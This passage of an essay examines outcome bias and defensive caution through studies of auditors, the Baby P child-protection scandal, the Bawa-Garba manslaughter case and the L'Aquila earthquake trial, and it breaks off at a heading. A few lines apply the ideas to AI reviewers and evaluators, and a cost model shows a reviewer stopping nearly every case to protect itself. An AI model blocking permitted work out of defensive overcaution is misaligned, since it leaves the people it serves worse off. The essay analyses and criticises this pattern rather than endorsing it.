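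In *Judgment by Outcomes*, Raanan Lipshitz (1995) replied that Hershey and Baron's argument was a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent: bad decisions cause bad outcomes, this outcome was bad, so the decision was bad. The deduction is invalid, but the probabilistic version is sound if one includes the base rate and doesn't treat a probability of 43% as proof. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias. That seems right, but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide whether a reviewer did a bad job.

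The objection applies to some of the experiments more than others. It barely applies to Baron and Hershey's own, which they designed to exclude it. They told their student participants that they had been given all the relevant information the decision-maker had, and in the gambling cases a roulette wheel decided the result, so the outcome could not reveal anything hidden. Baron and Hershey admitted that the students might have disbelieved the instructions, but the students had no good reason to.

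The studies of doctors are more open to it. The anaesthetists in Caplan, Posner and Cheney's study read case summaries, and an experienced anaesthetist might reasonably infer from a permanent injury that the patient had gone without oxygen for longer than the summary suggested. Such inferences could explain some of the 31-point drop. They are unlikely to explain all of it, particularly since Dutch doctors who were given no outcome had little trouble recognising good care from a written description.

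Baron and Hershey also accepted that punishment might properly depend on results even where assessments of a decision's quality should not. It is usually hard to find out what somebody knew, and severe harm is some evidence of severe negligence. A general rule of punishing worse outcomes more heavily might also set clearer precedents. Bayes' rule cannot show whether such punishment would make AI reviewers more careful or only more defensive.

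The most likely mistake in practice is to count the incident twice. An investigator first raises the probability of carelessness to 43% because of the incident, which is fair. The investigator then reads the work file knowing what went wrong, notices every remark that could have been a warning, and concludes that a careful reviewer would never have written it. If this makes a strong file seem only twice as likely to come from a careful reviewer as from a careless one, instead of ten times as likely, the final probability of carelessness is 27% instead of 7%. To avoid this, someone who does not know about the incident should judge the file first, and the investigator should account for the incident afterwards.

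## Auditors and social workers before and after a scandal

Reviewers see how the press and employers treat their colleagues after a failure, and may change how they work to avoid the same treatment. Researchers have counted the decisions of American auditors and English child protection social workers before and after a public disaster in each profession. Both groups raised the alarm more often afterwards. It is harder to tell whether they had become too cautious, because that depends on whether they had been cautious enough before.

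### When a reviewer should stop a case

Let *p* be the probability that a case will prove harmful if the reviewer passes it. Call the cost of a false approval *B* and the cost of a false alarm *D*. Passing the case then has an expected cost of *pB*, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Stopping is cheaper when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to

*p* > *D* ÷ (*B* + *D*).

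If a false alarm costs 5 units and a false approval costs 100, the reviewer should stop anything with more than a 4.8% chance of causing harm. (This assumes that stopping a harmful case prevents all of the harm.)

Blame makes a false approval worse for the reviewer but not for anyone else. A reviewer who expects a false approval to end their career may treat *B* as 1,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.5%. Suppose this reviewer gets 50 cases, each with a 2% chance of harm, and stops them all. On average, that prevents one harm of 100 units and creates 49 false alarms, which together do 245 units of damage. Defensive caution means protecting the reviewer in this way while leaving everyone else worse off.

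| How the reviewer feels the costs | *D* | *B* | Stops a case above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they really are | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Heavy blame for false approvals | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Heavy blame for false alarms | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Little blame for false approvals | 5 | 20 | 20% |

The bottom row matters for judging what happens after a scandal. If reviewers had been getting away with false approvals, a scandal that raised *B* from 20 to 100 would lower their threshold to where it should have been. An outsider would see a sudden rise in alarms whether the new threshold was right or too low.

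### Auditors who look and find nothing

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts are materially wrong. Auditors are required to show "professional scepticism", which means noticing red flags and following them up. Most red flags turn out to have innocent explanations, so a good auditor will raise a lot of false alarms, and following them up takes time and irritates the client.

Supervisors seem to hold those false alarms against their staff. In experiments reported in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016), supervisors gave an appropriately sceptical junior auditor lower ratings when the extra checks uncovered no misstatement, so here outcome bias penalised caution. A later summary by two of the researchers, Schaefer and Brazel's *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, adds that the penalty persisted even when the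 supervisor had approved the extra checks. A supervisor who agreed beforehand that something was worth checking has no good reason to mark someone down for checking it.

A replication with the same main title, by Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), produced the same pattern. The researchers also tried a remedy aimed at the budget overruns that extra checks cause, but it failed.

Marshall, Mullis and colleagues disagree that supervisors penalise auditors for searches that find nothing. They ran two experiments with practising auditors that separated the decision to investigate from its result and from the extra hours it took. Auditors who found a misstatement again got better ratings than those who didn't, but Marshall and colleagues concluded that supervisors were rewarding the find, not penalising the empty search or the extra hours. The difference matters to a junior auditor deciding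 whether to investigate a red flag. If a find raises the rating and an empty search leaves it unchanged, the auditor has good reason to look. But since most searches are empty, it may be safer to ignore the red flag if an empty search lowers the rating.

Rewarding people for reasonable checks that find nothing can backfire, though it is an obvious remedy. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes three experiments by Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer. In the first, 112 auditors with three to five years' experience reviewed a case containing a red flag. The researchers told half of them that they had earlier been rewarded for such checks. Those auditors were less likely to act on the new red flag. Their questionnaire answers suggested that the reward had surprised them, and that they had decided to stop rather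 than risk what they had gained.

The second experiment compared 36 auditors with 52 accounting graduate students. The auditors reacted as before, but the reward made the students more likely to follow up. Brazel thought that working in the profession had taught auditors to expect no thanks for scepticism. In the third, 71 students did considerably better when told that their supervisor consistently supported such checks. But that experiment included no practising auditors, the group the one-off reward had put off. If an AI company praises one evaluator for delaying a launch over a false alarm, the others might likewise treat the praise as a fluke.

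An easier remedy is to have supervisors consider the junior auditor's position before they write the review. Brown and Millar (2023) tested this in *A Matter of Perspective*. Some supervisors were asked to think about the difficulties the junior had faced and jot a few down, as Mitchael explained in *A Mile in Their Shoes*. According to the conference abstract of Brown and Millar's paper, these supervisors were then equally likely to rate a properly sceptical junior "above expectations" whether or not the checks had found anything. This worked better than telling people to ignore the outcome did in the hindsight experiments, perhaps because it gives supervisors something else to think about.

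Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer asked 127 auditors to rate a junior whose red flag had turned out to have an innocent explanation, and compared the ratings with 19 facts about the raters. NC State's *How to Build a Team of 'Appropriately Skeptical' Financial Statement Auditors* lists three that were strongly associated with generous ratings. The generous supervisors tended to suspend judgement, had received rewards for their own scepticism, and had worked in places where juniors and seniors consulted each other. A survey like this can't show that the workplace made them generous, but the result fits the experiment in which consistent support helped.

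### Going-concern warnings after Enron

The American energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid much of its debt. Andersen collapsed the following year, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened regulation of auditors.

Auditors must add a "going-concern" warning to their report when they have substantial doubt that a client can stay in business for about the next year. They do not promise to predict the future, but a clean report looks like a false approval if the company soon goes bankrupt, and a warning looks like a false alarm if it survives.

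*Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2005) examined 226 financially stressed companies that entered bankruptcy between 2000 and 2003. After December 2001, auditors were more likely to have given a warning before the bankruptcy, as one would expect if they had lowered their threshold for giving one.

The study cannot show how the number of false alarms changed, because it includes only companies that went bankrupt. If the share of these companies that auditors had warned about rose from 50% to 70%, for example, auditors might have become better at recognising which companies would fail, or they might have begun warning about nearly every company in difficulty. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how often auditors warned about companies that survived.

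Accounting firms could also have protected themselves by dropping their riskiest clients. A list of bankruptcies wouldn't show this either. Researchers would need to know which clients changed auditor, who ended the relationship, and whether a smaller firm took them on. If the big firms did drop risky clients, their own records would have improved while the risk moved to auditors with fewer resources.

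It is also uncertain whether fear of blame caused the rise in warnings. The new law arrived within months of the scandal, so their effects are hard to separate. *The Global Financial Crisis*, a study of American bankruptcies from 2004 to 2010, found another significant rise in warnings after that crisis began, even after controlling for other factors. Regulators and the business press had been complaining that auditors gave too little warning. Auditors apparently become more cautious in hard times generally, and their critics may not notice the change.

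The years just before the Enron scandal may not be a good baseline. A 1995 law had significantly reduced auditors' exposure to lawsuits over publicly traded clients, as Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama noted in *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (2006). If that law had made auditors too relaxed, some of their caution after the scandal was a correction.

### Baby P and the dismissal of Sharon Shoesmith

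In England, councils are responsible for protecting children from abuse. When social workers believe that a child is suffering significant harm at home, or is likely to, the council can ask a family court for an order that lets it take the child into care. A false approval leaves a child with people who go on to hurt them. A false alarm can also harm the child, if they are taken from a family that would have coped.

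Peter Connelly died on 3 August 2007 in Haringey, north London, aged 17 months. He had been on the council's child protection register for some months. The trial of his mother, her boyfriend and the boyfriend's brother ended on 11 November 2008, when the public knew him as "Baby P". The court cleared all three of murder and manslaughter, but they were guilty of causing or allowing his death. Much of the public anger was at the council, which had also been responsible for protecting Victoria Climbié, a child whose death had led to a national inquiry a few years earlier.

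Sharon Shoesmith, Haringey's director of children's services, had been a teacher and school inspector. A deputy with a social work background ran child protection from day to day. According to the Court of Appeal judgment reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Shoesmith v Ofsted & Others* (2011), the Secretary of State, Ed Balls, asked for an urgent inspection the day after the trial. Such inspections usually took five months, but he wanted a report by 1 December. *The Sun* was running a petition for Shoesmith's dismissal at the time.

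The inspectors, led by Ofsted, delivered a very critical report on the whole local system, including the police and the health service. As usual, their report named no individuals. But at a private meeting on 1 December, the inspectors criticised Shoesmith personally to Balls. Within hours he removed her from her post at a press conference. She learned of it from the television news, before she had seen the report. Haringey dismissed her later that month without notice or compensation.

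In May 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that Shoesmith's removal and dismissal were both unlawful because neither Balls nor Haringey had treated her fairly. Lord Justice Maurice Kay wrote that "accountability" was "not synonymous with 'Heads must roll'". He reasoned that an accountable person has to explain what happened and must therefore have a proper chance to do so. The court upheld the inspection. It held that Shoesmith was entitled not to be "simply and summarily scapegoated", but took no view on whether she deserved to lose her job. The Supreme Court refused to hear appeals from the government and Haringey (Personnel Today, *Supreme Court rejects appeal against Sharon Shoesmith ruling*).

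The ruling shows how far her treatment was from the foresight standard, though it did not find that she had done her job well. Nobody can judge what a manager knew, or could reasonably have found out, without asking her. By the time the court ruled, every other children's services director in England had had two and a half years to think about her treatment.

### More applications to take children into care

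Cafcass, the public body that represents children in the family courts, counts councils' applications for care orders. Guy, Blessington and Green (2012), in *Three weeks in November... three years on*, gave its totals for England:

| Year (April to March) | Care applications | Per 10,000 children |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 6,323 | 5.8 |
| 2008–09 | 6,488 | 5.9 |
| 2009–10 | 8,832 | 8.0 |
| 2010–11 | 9,204 | 8.3 |
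| 2011–12 | 10,218 | 9.2 |

Monthly applications for care proceedings rose quickly after the trial. Councils made 592 in November 2008, 96 more than in October, and 716 in December, according to CYP Now's *Care proceeding applications soar after Baby P case* (2009). The total for 2008–09 barely rose, though, because the year had begun with a slump.

That slump makes some of the best-known comparisons misleading. *The Impact of the Baby Peter Case on Applications for Care Orders* (Macleod, Hart and colleagues, 2010) found that applications fell by 26% in April to June 2008. New court rules had just begun to require more preparation, and councils had started paying much more of the courts' costs. Applications were already recovering by July to September, before the publicity. The Independent's *Children in care numbers soar* (2009) therefore compared a peak with a low point when it reported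 that applications in June 2009 were more than double those of a year earlier (784 against 368).

London was the only part of the country where applications did not dip that spring, and its boroughs had been piloting the new rules since 2007. This suggests that the rules caused the dip elsewhere, and that some of the winter surge came from cases that councils had postponed.

Catching up can't explain why applications were still 62% above their 2007–08 level three years later, but a lot else changed in those years. A recession began, and Carson (2009) reported that the authorities did not know how much of the rise came from the publicity and how much from families breaking down under financial strain. Social workers told Macleod and colleagues about rising births, closer work between agencies, and police forces that now automatically passed on suspected domestic violence. Applications kept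 rising long after the scandal. *The rising demand of care applications*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that Cafcass received 1,092 in December 2015 alone, although many had expected applications to fall back after the initial spike.

The speed of the jump suggests that the publicity caused it, since a new referral normally takes longer than a few weeks to reach court. Councils must have been bringing cases they already knew about. It is much harder to tell how much of the lasting increase the scandal caused, because every council in England heard about Baby P in the same week, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

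Researchers in other fields can sometimes find a comparison group. *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional footballers after narrow wins and narrow losses, where luck largely decides the result. Coaches cut ratings sharply after a loss, and turnover among the players tripled. Studies of a national scandal have no comparison group like the teams that narrowly won.

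### Were the extra applications justified?

In a court case of this kind, a children's guardian, who is an experienced social worker, represents the child and scrutinises the council's plan. Cafcass surveyed guardians about applications made in the three weeks after the trial, and again about applications from the same three weeks of 2011.

| Guardians' view of the timing | November 2008 | November 2011 |
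|---|---|---|
| Too early | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| About right | 53.7% | 67.1% |
| Too late | 43.9% | 28.8% |

Only 55 of 269 guardians answered the first survey, covering 82 cases. The second had a much better response, with 203 guardians covering 247 cases. In 85% of those cases, the guardian thought the council had no alternative to going to court.

These figures are averages, so the unnecessary applications might be concentrated among the extra ones. But the increase since 2007–08 made up 38% of all applications in 2011–12, so even if every premature application was an extra one, only about one extra application in nine came too early. By the same calculation, guardians saw a possible alternative in at most 38% of the extra applications. If the guardians were right and those three weeks were typical, most of the extra applications were justified, and councils had previously been leaving some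 children at home for too long.

The guardians may have been wrong about the timing of applications. They answered after learning more about the family than the council had known when it applied, which could make it seem that the council should have acted sooner. They had also lived through the same scandal, and almost half of those who explained the rise in applications mentioned Baby P. In a third survey, the share of applications that guardians considered late went back up to 39%. One explanation, according to Family Law's *Research shows social workers are taking the right actions*, was that guardians had become less tolerant of delay. If so, their standard was changing along with the practice they were judging.

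The surveys also covered only cases that reached court, and false alarms seem to have been more common before that stage. Teachers, doctors, police and neighbours refer children to social workers, who decide which cases to pursue. One team leader told Macleod and colleagues that referrals had risen from about 130 a month to 160 in November and December 2008. In another council, more than half of the referrals immediately after the publicity did not merit even an initial assessment. Social workers dealt with these false alarms before they reached court, so the court figures don't include them.

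Justified alarms use up capacity too. According to Community Care, 986 care cases had no guardian at the end of August 2009. In those cases the council had acted, but the child was waiting for someone to represent them. In a full version of the cost model, *D* would rise with the number of alarms, because each alarm delays the others.

### Who still wanted the job

Vacancy figures give only limited support to newspaper reports that the Baby P scandal drove people out of social work. Community Care, a magazine for the profession, found that 13.2% of children's social work posts were vacant in early 2009, compared with 9.5% in 2006. But the earlier survey used stricter definitions, and most of the period between the two surveys came before the case was public.

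Haringey's reported vacancy rate depended heavily on whether posts filled by agency workers counted as vacant. A news story archived by News Sniffer gave the rate in November 2008 as 33.8%. Two months later, Community Care (2009) put it at 4%, with nine of 204 posts vacant. Agency workers were filling another 62 posts, and counting those as vacant gives 35%, almost the same as in November. The council was already short of permanent staff before the scandal could have had much effect on recruitment, and the shortage had not eased two months later.

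The evidence on morale is stronger. Twenty-three of the 37 directors of children's services who answered Macleod and colleagues' survey reported some effect on staff morale, and interviewees broadly agreed that the scandal had directly caused this. They also described more stress-related sick leave and said that experienced colleagues had left for agencies. The evidence that potential recruits were choosing other careers was anecdotal.

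Macleod and colleagues were less able to find out whether social workers had become defensive. Several interviewees said this was happening, but always in another team, council or agency, and hardly anyone described doing it themselves. Some warned the researchers that after so much public criticism, social workers found it extremely hard to reflect openly on their own practice.

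## The Bawa-Garba case and candour among British doctors

After the Baby P scandal, some English social workers found it hard to reflect openly on their own practice. In 2018, many British doctors believed that prosecutors had used a colleague's written reflections to convict her of manslaughter, and some said they had stopped writing honestly about their own mistakes. They had lost some of their *candour*, the readiness to record doubts, errors and near misses even when the record could be used against them.

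### The death of Jack Adcock

Jack Adcock was six and had Down's syndrome. On 18 February 2011 his GP sent him to Leicester Royal Infirmary with vomiting, diarrhoea and shallow breathing. He had pneumonia, and the infection had put him into septic shock, in which the circulation fails. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, was the most senior junior doctor on duty in the admissions unit. She treated him at first for gastroenteritis and dehydration. Burnett, Etherton and Rafferty (2018), in *Bawa-Garba v GMC*, summarised the day:

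| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.15 am | Jack arrives, limp and unresponsive |
| 10.45 am | Bawa-Garba orders blood tests |
| 12.01 pm | Staff X-ray his chest |
| 3 pm | By her account, she sees the X-ray and prescribes antibiotics |
| About 4 pm | Nurses give the antibiotics |
| 4.15 pm | She receives the blood results |
| 4.30 pm | She tells the consultant about the pneumonia, and says that Jack is much better |
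| 6.30 pm | She speaks to the consultant again and raises no concerns |
| 7.45 pm | Jack's heart fails |
| 9.20 pm | Jack dies |

Bawa-Garba was working her first shift in an acute setting since returning from 14 months of maternity leave. She was covering the admissions unit, the emergency department and the ward, and worked for 12 or 13 hours without a break. A computer failure delayed the blood results. The hospital was short of permanent nurses, and an agency nurse, Isabel Amaro, switched off Jack's oxygen monitor without telling Bawa-Garba. The hospital's own investigation also found failings by consultants and no system to ensure that a consultant reviewed such patients.

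### Conviction, removal and reinstatement

Prosecutors told Bawa-Garba in 2012 that they would not charge her, but changed their minds after the inquest. In November 2015 a jury convicted her and Amaro of gross negligence manslaughter and acquitted the ward sister. Bawa-Garba received a two-year suspended prison sentence.

In June 2017 a medical tribunal suspended Bawa-Garba from practice for 12 months. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, wanted her struck off the register, which bars a doctor from practice for at least five years. The GMC explained in *Our appeal of the original sanction* that it thought the tribunal had wrongly reopened the jury's findings. The High Court agreed and struck her off on 25 January 2018. On 13 August the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and restored the suspension. It held that the jury's job was to decide whether she was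 guilty of a past offence, while the tribunal's was to decide what protecting the public now required, and that the tribunal could consider the hospital's failings. She later returned to work.

The case for holding Bawa-Garba responsible is stronger than many of her supporters acknowledged. Jack had cold hands and feet, bluish lips and slow circulation when he arrived, and the prosecution presented evidence that any competent junior doctor would have recognised shock. She didn't look at the X-ray for three hours, and she didn't properly reassess her first diagnosis or ask a consultant for help. The jury heard about the computer failure, the staffing and the nurse's mistakes, and the judge told them that her conduct had to be "truly exceptionally bad" for a conviction. Even the tribunal that let her keep her career found that she had fallen far below the expected standard.

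In Bawa-Garba's favour, a defence expert testified that Jack's symptoms were subtle and that septic shock was difficult to diagnose. The sentencing judge found no evidence that she had been lazy or selfish, and said that Jack's apparent improvement had falsely reassured her. She worked safely at the hospital for almost four more years, and her supervisors ranked her in the top third of her trainee group. The tribunal thought she was no more likely than any other reasonably competent doctor to have a similar lapse.

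She probably did make serious mistakes, some of which a tired doctor on a chaotic shift could still have avoided. It is much harder to know whether they were *exceptionally* bad. The experts who judged her care knew that Jack had died, and anaesthetists in an earlier experiment rated the same care much lower when the injury was permanent. Manslaughter also requires a death, so another doctor who made all the same mistakes could not have been tried for it if the child had recovered, and nobody knows how often that happens.

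On paper, English law applies something like the foresight standard. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (2018) sets out the principles from *R v Rose*, a 2017 case in which the Court of Appeal overturned an optometrist's conviction. The risk of death must have been serious and obvious given what the defendant knew at the time. It isn't enough that a further examination might have revealed something life-threatening. This protects people from hindsight, but it has an awkward consequence for anyone whose job is to look for danger: a person who fails to examine something may be safer from prosecution than one who examines it and misjudges what they see. (Regulators and employers can still punish the failure to look.)

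### The dispute over her reflections

British trainee doctors keep an online portfolio in which they write about their cases, including their mistakes. The portfolio is meant to help them learn, and they need it to progress in their training. After the High Court struck Bawa-Garba off, reports spread that prosecutors had used her portfolio against her.

The Medical Protection Society, which had represented her at the trial, denied this. Bradshaw (2018), in *E-portfolios and the Dr Bawa-Garba case*, wrote that the portfolio was not part of the documentary evidence before the court and jury, and that the court had considered reflections irrelevant to the facts. The prosecutor told the GPs' magazine Pulse the same. Pulse's *Revealed* adds that the judge's 160-page summing-up did not mention her reflections.

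But some of her reflections did reach the case. After Jack's death she had met the duty consultant, Stephen O'Riordan, to discuss what had gone wrong, and his notes of the conversation formed part of his witness evidence. According to NHS England's *ROAN information sheet 12*, an unsigned training form was attached to that evidence, but the jury did not consider it. One of the sources for the original news story, who wrote the Royal College of Physicians blog post *The role of reflection in the post Bawa-Garba era* (2018), had obtained the form and was disturbed that the conversation took place in a hospital canteen. An opinion piece in Pulse argued that the prosecutor had read documents containing her comments before cross-examining her.

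Contrary to the popular account, the jury that convicted Bawa-Garba did not read her portfolio. Doctors still had reason to worry, because a record of a talk with a senior colleague, meant to help her learn, had ended up in the files of a criminal case.

Bawa-Garba's candour helped her at the tribunal. Her supervisor testified that she had reflected deeply, and the panel believed him. It did not find that she had complete insight, because she had not given evidence herself. The government's review later heard that reflective notes are far more likely to help a doctor than to harm one. Doctors may still give more weight to the small chance of prison when they decide what to write.

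### Did doctors become less candid?

Pulse's *Over half of GPs change or stop reflections following Bawa-Garba case* reports that 351 of 682 GPs (51.5%) surveyed in April 2018 said they had stopped or adapted their written reflections because of the case. One now left out dates and ages so that nobody could identify the patient. Another planned to include only positive reflections. The respondents were readers who chose to take part when anger about the case was at its height, so half is probably too high for GPs in general. But the survey also covered many other subjects, which should have made it less likely to attract people because they were upset about this one.

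Emery, Jackson and Herrick (2021), in *Trainee engagement with reflection in online portfolios*, interviewed seven trainee GPs and four trainers in South Yorkshire between March and June 2018. All seven trainees said they had changed what they wrote and were reluctant to submit accounts of mistakes and near misses. One said such accounts were the most useful reflections they had done, but that they would no longer write them. One trainer said they might advise trainees to leave out incidents with legal implications. The sample is too small to show how common this was, and the interviewer had raised the Bawa-Garba case with six of the seven trainees. But the trainees gave specific descriptions of their own behaviour, whereas the social workers after Baby P had mostly described other people's.

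The best-timed study found no measurable change in doctors' attitudes and intentions towards reflecting on their work and raising concerns. *Cross-sectional exploration of the impact of the Dr Bawa-Garba case* (Medisauskaite, Potts and colleagues, 2021) used a survey about professional conduct that happened to be under way when the High Court ruled. It compared 253 doctors who answered before the ruling, 149 who answered between the ruling and the successful appeal, and 71 who answered after the appeal. Belief that the GMC's disciplinary procedures were fair did fall after the ruling, by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, and recovered about half of that after the appeal.

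That result deserves some weight, but the three groups contained different people. Of those who answered before the ruling, 74% had trained in Britain, compared with 38% of the last group. Medisauskaite and colleagues adjusted for this difference. They could not calculate a response rate. The GMC funded the project that supplied the data, although the researchers worked independently of the GMC.

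More importantly, they asked whether doctors intended to reflect but did not examine what doctors wrote. A GP who replaces a frank account with a vague one still intends to reflect, and still meets the requirement. One trainee told Pulse that he would now limit what he expressed and concentrate on describing how he reflected. All three results could therefore be true if doctors kept filling in the forms but many of them disclosed less. Nobody seems to have measured this properly, which would require taking entries from before and after January 2018, removing the dates, and having readers rate how much the doctor disclosed in each one.

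The fear lasted for years among some doctors. In *‘I feel many of my reflections are forced’*, a study of GP trainees who had qualified abroad, some still mentioned the case as a reason to edit what they wrote.

There is much less evidence that doctors avoided risky posts. An anonymous GP close to retirement told Pulse that they would happily leave if their refusal to reflect became an issue. We can't tell from anecdotes like this how much effect the case had, because workload and pay were already driving doctors out.

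The American nurse RaDonda Vaught was prosecuted after reporting her own mistake. In December 2017, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, she meant to give a sedative to Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient. She overrode a safeguard on the drug cabinet, took out a drug that paralyses the muscles, missed the warning on the vial, and gave the drug to Murphey, who died. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation. Her mistakes were serious by any standard, and the case against her did not depend only on hindsight. Nursing organisations warned that the verdict would discourage others from reporting errors. That prediction is hard to check because the United States has no national count of nursing errors, and a fall in reports at one hospital could mean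 either that nurses made fewer errors or that they reported fewer of them.

### The Williams review

In February 2018 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, asked the surgeon Norman Williams to review how the law of gross negligence manslaughter applied to healthcare. Williams found that prosecutions were very rare. Since 1994, prosecutors had charged 47 healthcare professionals over 38 deaths. Courts had convicted 23 of them but overturned four of those convictions on appeal. Investigations were more common. Since 2013 the Crown Prosecution Service had dealt with 151 suspected cases, of which seven had led to a prosecution and 16 were still open.

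The panel heard that some doctors had stopped recording reflections for fear that the GMC would demand them. Nobody could give an example of the GMC doing this, and it had promised not to. Williams still recommended removing the GMC's power to demand reflections, because the fear itself was doing damage.

Williams rejected legal privilege for doctors' reflections, which would have kept them out of court altogether. The GMC and the Medical Protection Society had both asked for it, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors’ reflective statements should be legally privileged, General Medical Council says*. Williams replied that no other profession had such an exemption and that courts should see any relevant evidence. Terence Stephenson, then the GMC's chair, called this "a huge disappointment" in *Terence Stephenson on the Williams review* (2018).

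Williams also recommended ending the GMC's right to appeal against its own tribunals' decisions. He concluded that the power had made doctors afraid of their regulator, although its appeals usually succeeded and he did not think it had brought too many. A separate oversight body would keep a similar right. The government accepted all his recommendations (NHS England, *Williams Review into Gross Negligence Manslaughter in Healthcare*, 2019), but the GMC still has its right of appeal. In 2026 ministers moved to keep it, and the doctors' union, the BMA (2026), began legal action over their justification for this change of policy. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026) opened on 3 December.

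### The substitution test

Most staff who make a mistake deal with a manager and never see a courtroom. In March 2018, while Williams was still hearing evidence, the body then overseeing English hospitals published a guide for those managers. It is an attempt at a *just culture*, a policy that treats honest error, risky conduct and recklessness differently, whatever harm followed. The manager works through five questions in order:

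1. Did the person intend to cause harm?
2. Was illness or substance abuse involved?
3. Did the person knowingly depart from a protocol that was workable and in routine use?
4. Would a colleague with comparable experience and qualifications have done the same in similar circumstances?
5. Were there significant mitigating circumstances?

The fourth is the *substitution test*. If a comparable colleague would have done the same, disciplining or replacing this person will not prevent the next accident, and the manager should look for the cause in the system. Under the guide, the manager also checks at this stage whether the person missed out on training or lacked the usual supervision.

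The test works better on one decision at a time than on a whole shift, and its result depends heavily on who counts as comparable. Bawa-Garba fails it when compared with a rested registrar on a normal day, but she might pass it for her first diagnosis when compared with one just back from 14 months' leave and covering three areas without blood results. It is harder to believe that most doctors in that position would have gone all day without asking a consultant to see Jack.

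Comparing a doctor with what a colleague would have done is also open to hindsight bias, because people's guesses about the colleague change once they know the outcome. After a child's death, a manager will tend to imagine a colleague who is more capable than a comparable one. It would be fairer to describe the shift to several real registrars, stop before Jack collapses, and ask each what they would do next.

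### A safe space, and what families may lose

The Health and Care Act 2022 gave candour some legal protection. It created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England without assigning blame. HSSIB can require people to answer questions, but disclosing their answers without authority is a criminal offence, a protection known as the "safe space". Disclosure is allowed in some cases, for instance where patients face a serious and continuing risk, and the High Court can order it if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations. Two doctors who spoke to Pulse pointed to the airline industry as a better model, and one described its approach as reflection without blame.

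The safe space covers only HSSIB's investigations, which are few. It doesn't cover doctors' portfolios or a hospital's own inquiry into a death, so it wouldn't have protected O'Riordan's notes of his conversation with Bawa-Garba even if it had existed in 2011.

Bereaved families have good reason to object to this secrecy. If a nurse told investigators that she had warned a doctor at noon, the parents might never learn who said it. Williams heard from such families and concluded that they want openness, a thorough investigation and an honest explanation of what went wrong.

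One reply is that the law protects statements, not the underlying facts. Courts can still obtain medical records, HSSIB publishes its findings, and staff still have a professional duty to be open with families. Another reply is that the nurse might have said nothing without protection, in which case the family loses nothing through the secrecy. This second reply depends on protection making people more candid, and research on the Bawa-Garba case does not settle whether it does. It also fails if the nurse would have spoken anyway.

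The government's 2026 *Health Bill* would abolish HSSIB and move its work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and regulates hospitals. Ministers say the safe space will survive. Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'* reports the Commission's concern that its investigators would hold safety information that its regulators could neither see nor act on. In TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*, HSSIB's interim chief, Rosie Benneyworth, told MPs that organisations across the country currently invite her investigators in, and that the changes might put this at risk. She wanted the Bill to be much clearer about protecting what people disclose.

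## The L'Aquila earthquake and the scientists who were convicted

Italian prosecutors charged six scientists and engineers over what they had said at a one-hour meeting before the L'Aquila earthquake, although most of the public had heard only a much more reassuring message from a government official. In 2012, a court convicted the six experts and the official of manslaughter. Higher courts later cleared the experts but not the official.

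### The meeting of 31 March 2009

Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, a city in the mountains of central Italy, since late 2008. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, reports about 50 in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. One of the strongest, at magnitude 4.1, came on 30 March. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur seismologist, was alarming people by using radon gas to predict a large earthquake, a method mainstream scientists don't accept. Meanwhile, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks.

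Guido Bertolaso, who ran the national Department of Civil Protection, phoned the regional councillor Daniela Stati to complain about that announcement. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) translates the call from the trial judgment. Bertolaso told Stati that her staff must never say there would be no more earthquakes. He said he was sending the country's best experts to L'Aquila "because we want to reassure and calm people". According to Bertolaso, the experts would explain that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy and prevented "the big one".

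That is wrong because a hundred magnitude-4 tremors would release less than 4% of the energy of a magnitude-6.3 earthquake. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the larger earthquake releases roughly 2,800 times as much as a single magnitude-4 tremor.

The experts met the next evening. Most belonged to the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Department. According to the minutes, as the Geological Society reported them, the seismologist Enzo Boschi called a large earthquake "improbable, although not impossible". Claudio Eva thought it very unlikely but said that nobody could rule it out. Franco Barberi, the commission's deputy president, saw no reason to treat a series of small tremors as the precursor of a major one. He also said that a big earthquake would hit L'Aquila sooner or later, and that the only defence was better planning and stronger buildings.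 Stati ended the meeting by thanking the experts for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had done so in a television interview earlier that day. He said that there was no danger and that scientists kept telling him the situation was favourable because the tremors were continuously discharging energy. He added that people would do better to have a glass of Montepulciano than to worry. A press conference followed the meeting, but according to Imperiale and Vanclay, broadcasters used the interview instead.

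Many people in L'Aquila had a custom of going outside after a strong shock, in case a worse one followed. Shocks of about magnitude 4 came at 10.48 pm on 5 April and 12.39 am on 6 April. Some families who would once have left their homes stayed inside. At 3.32 am an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck the city and killed 309 people.

### What the prosecutors alleged

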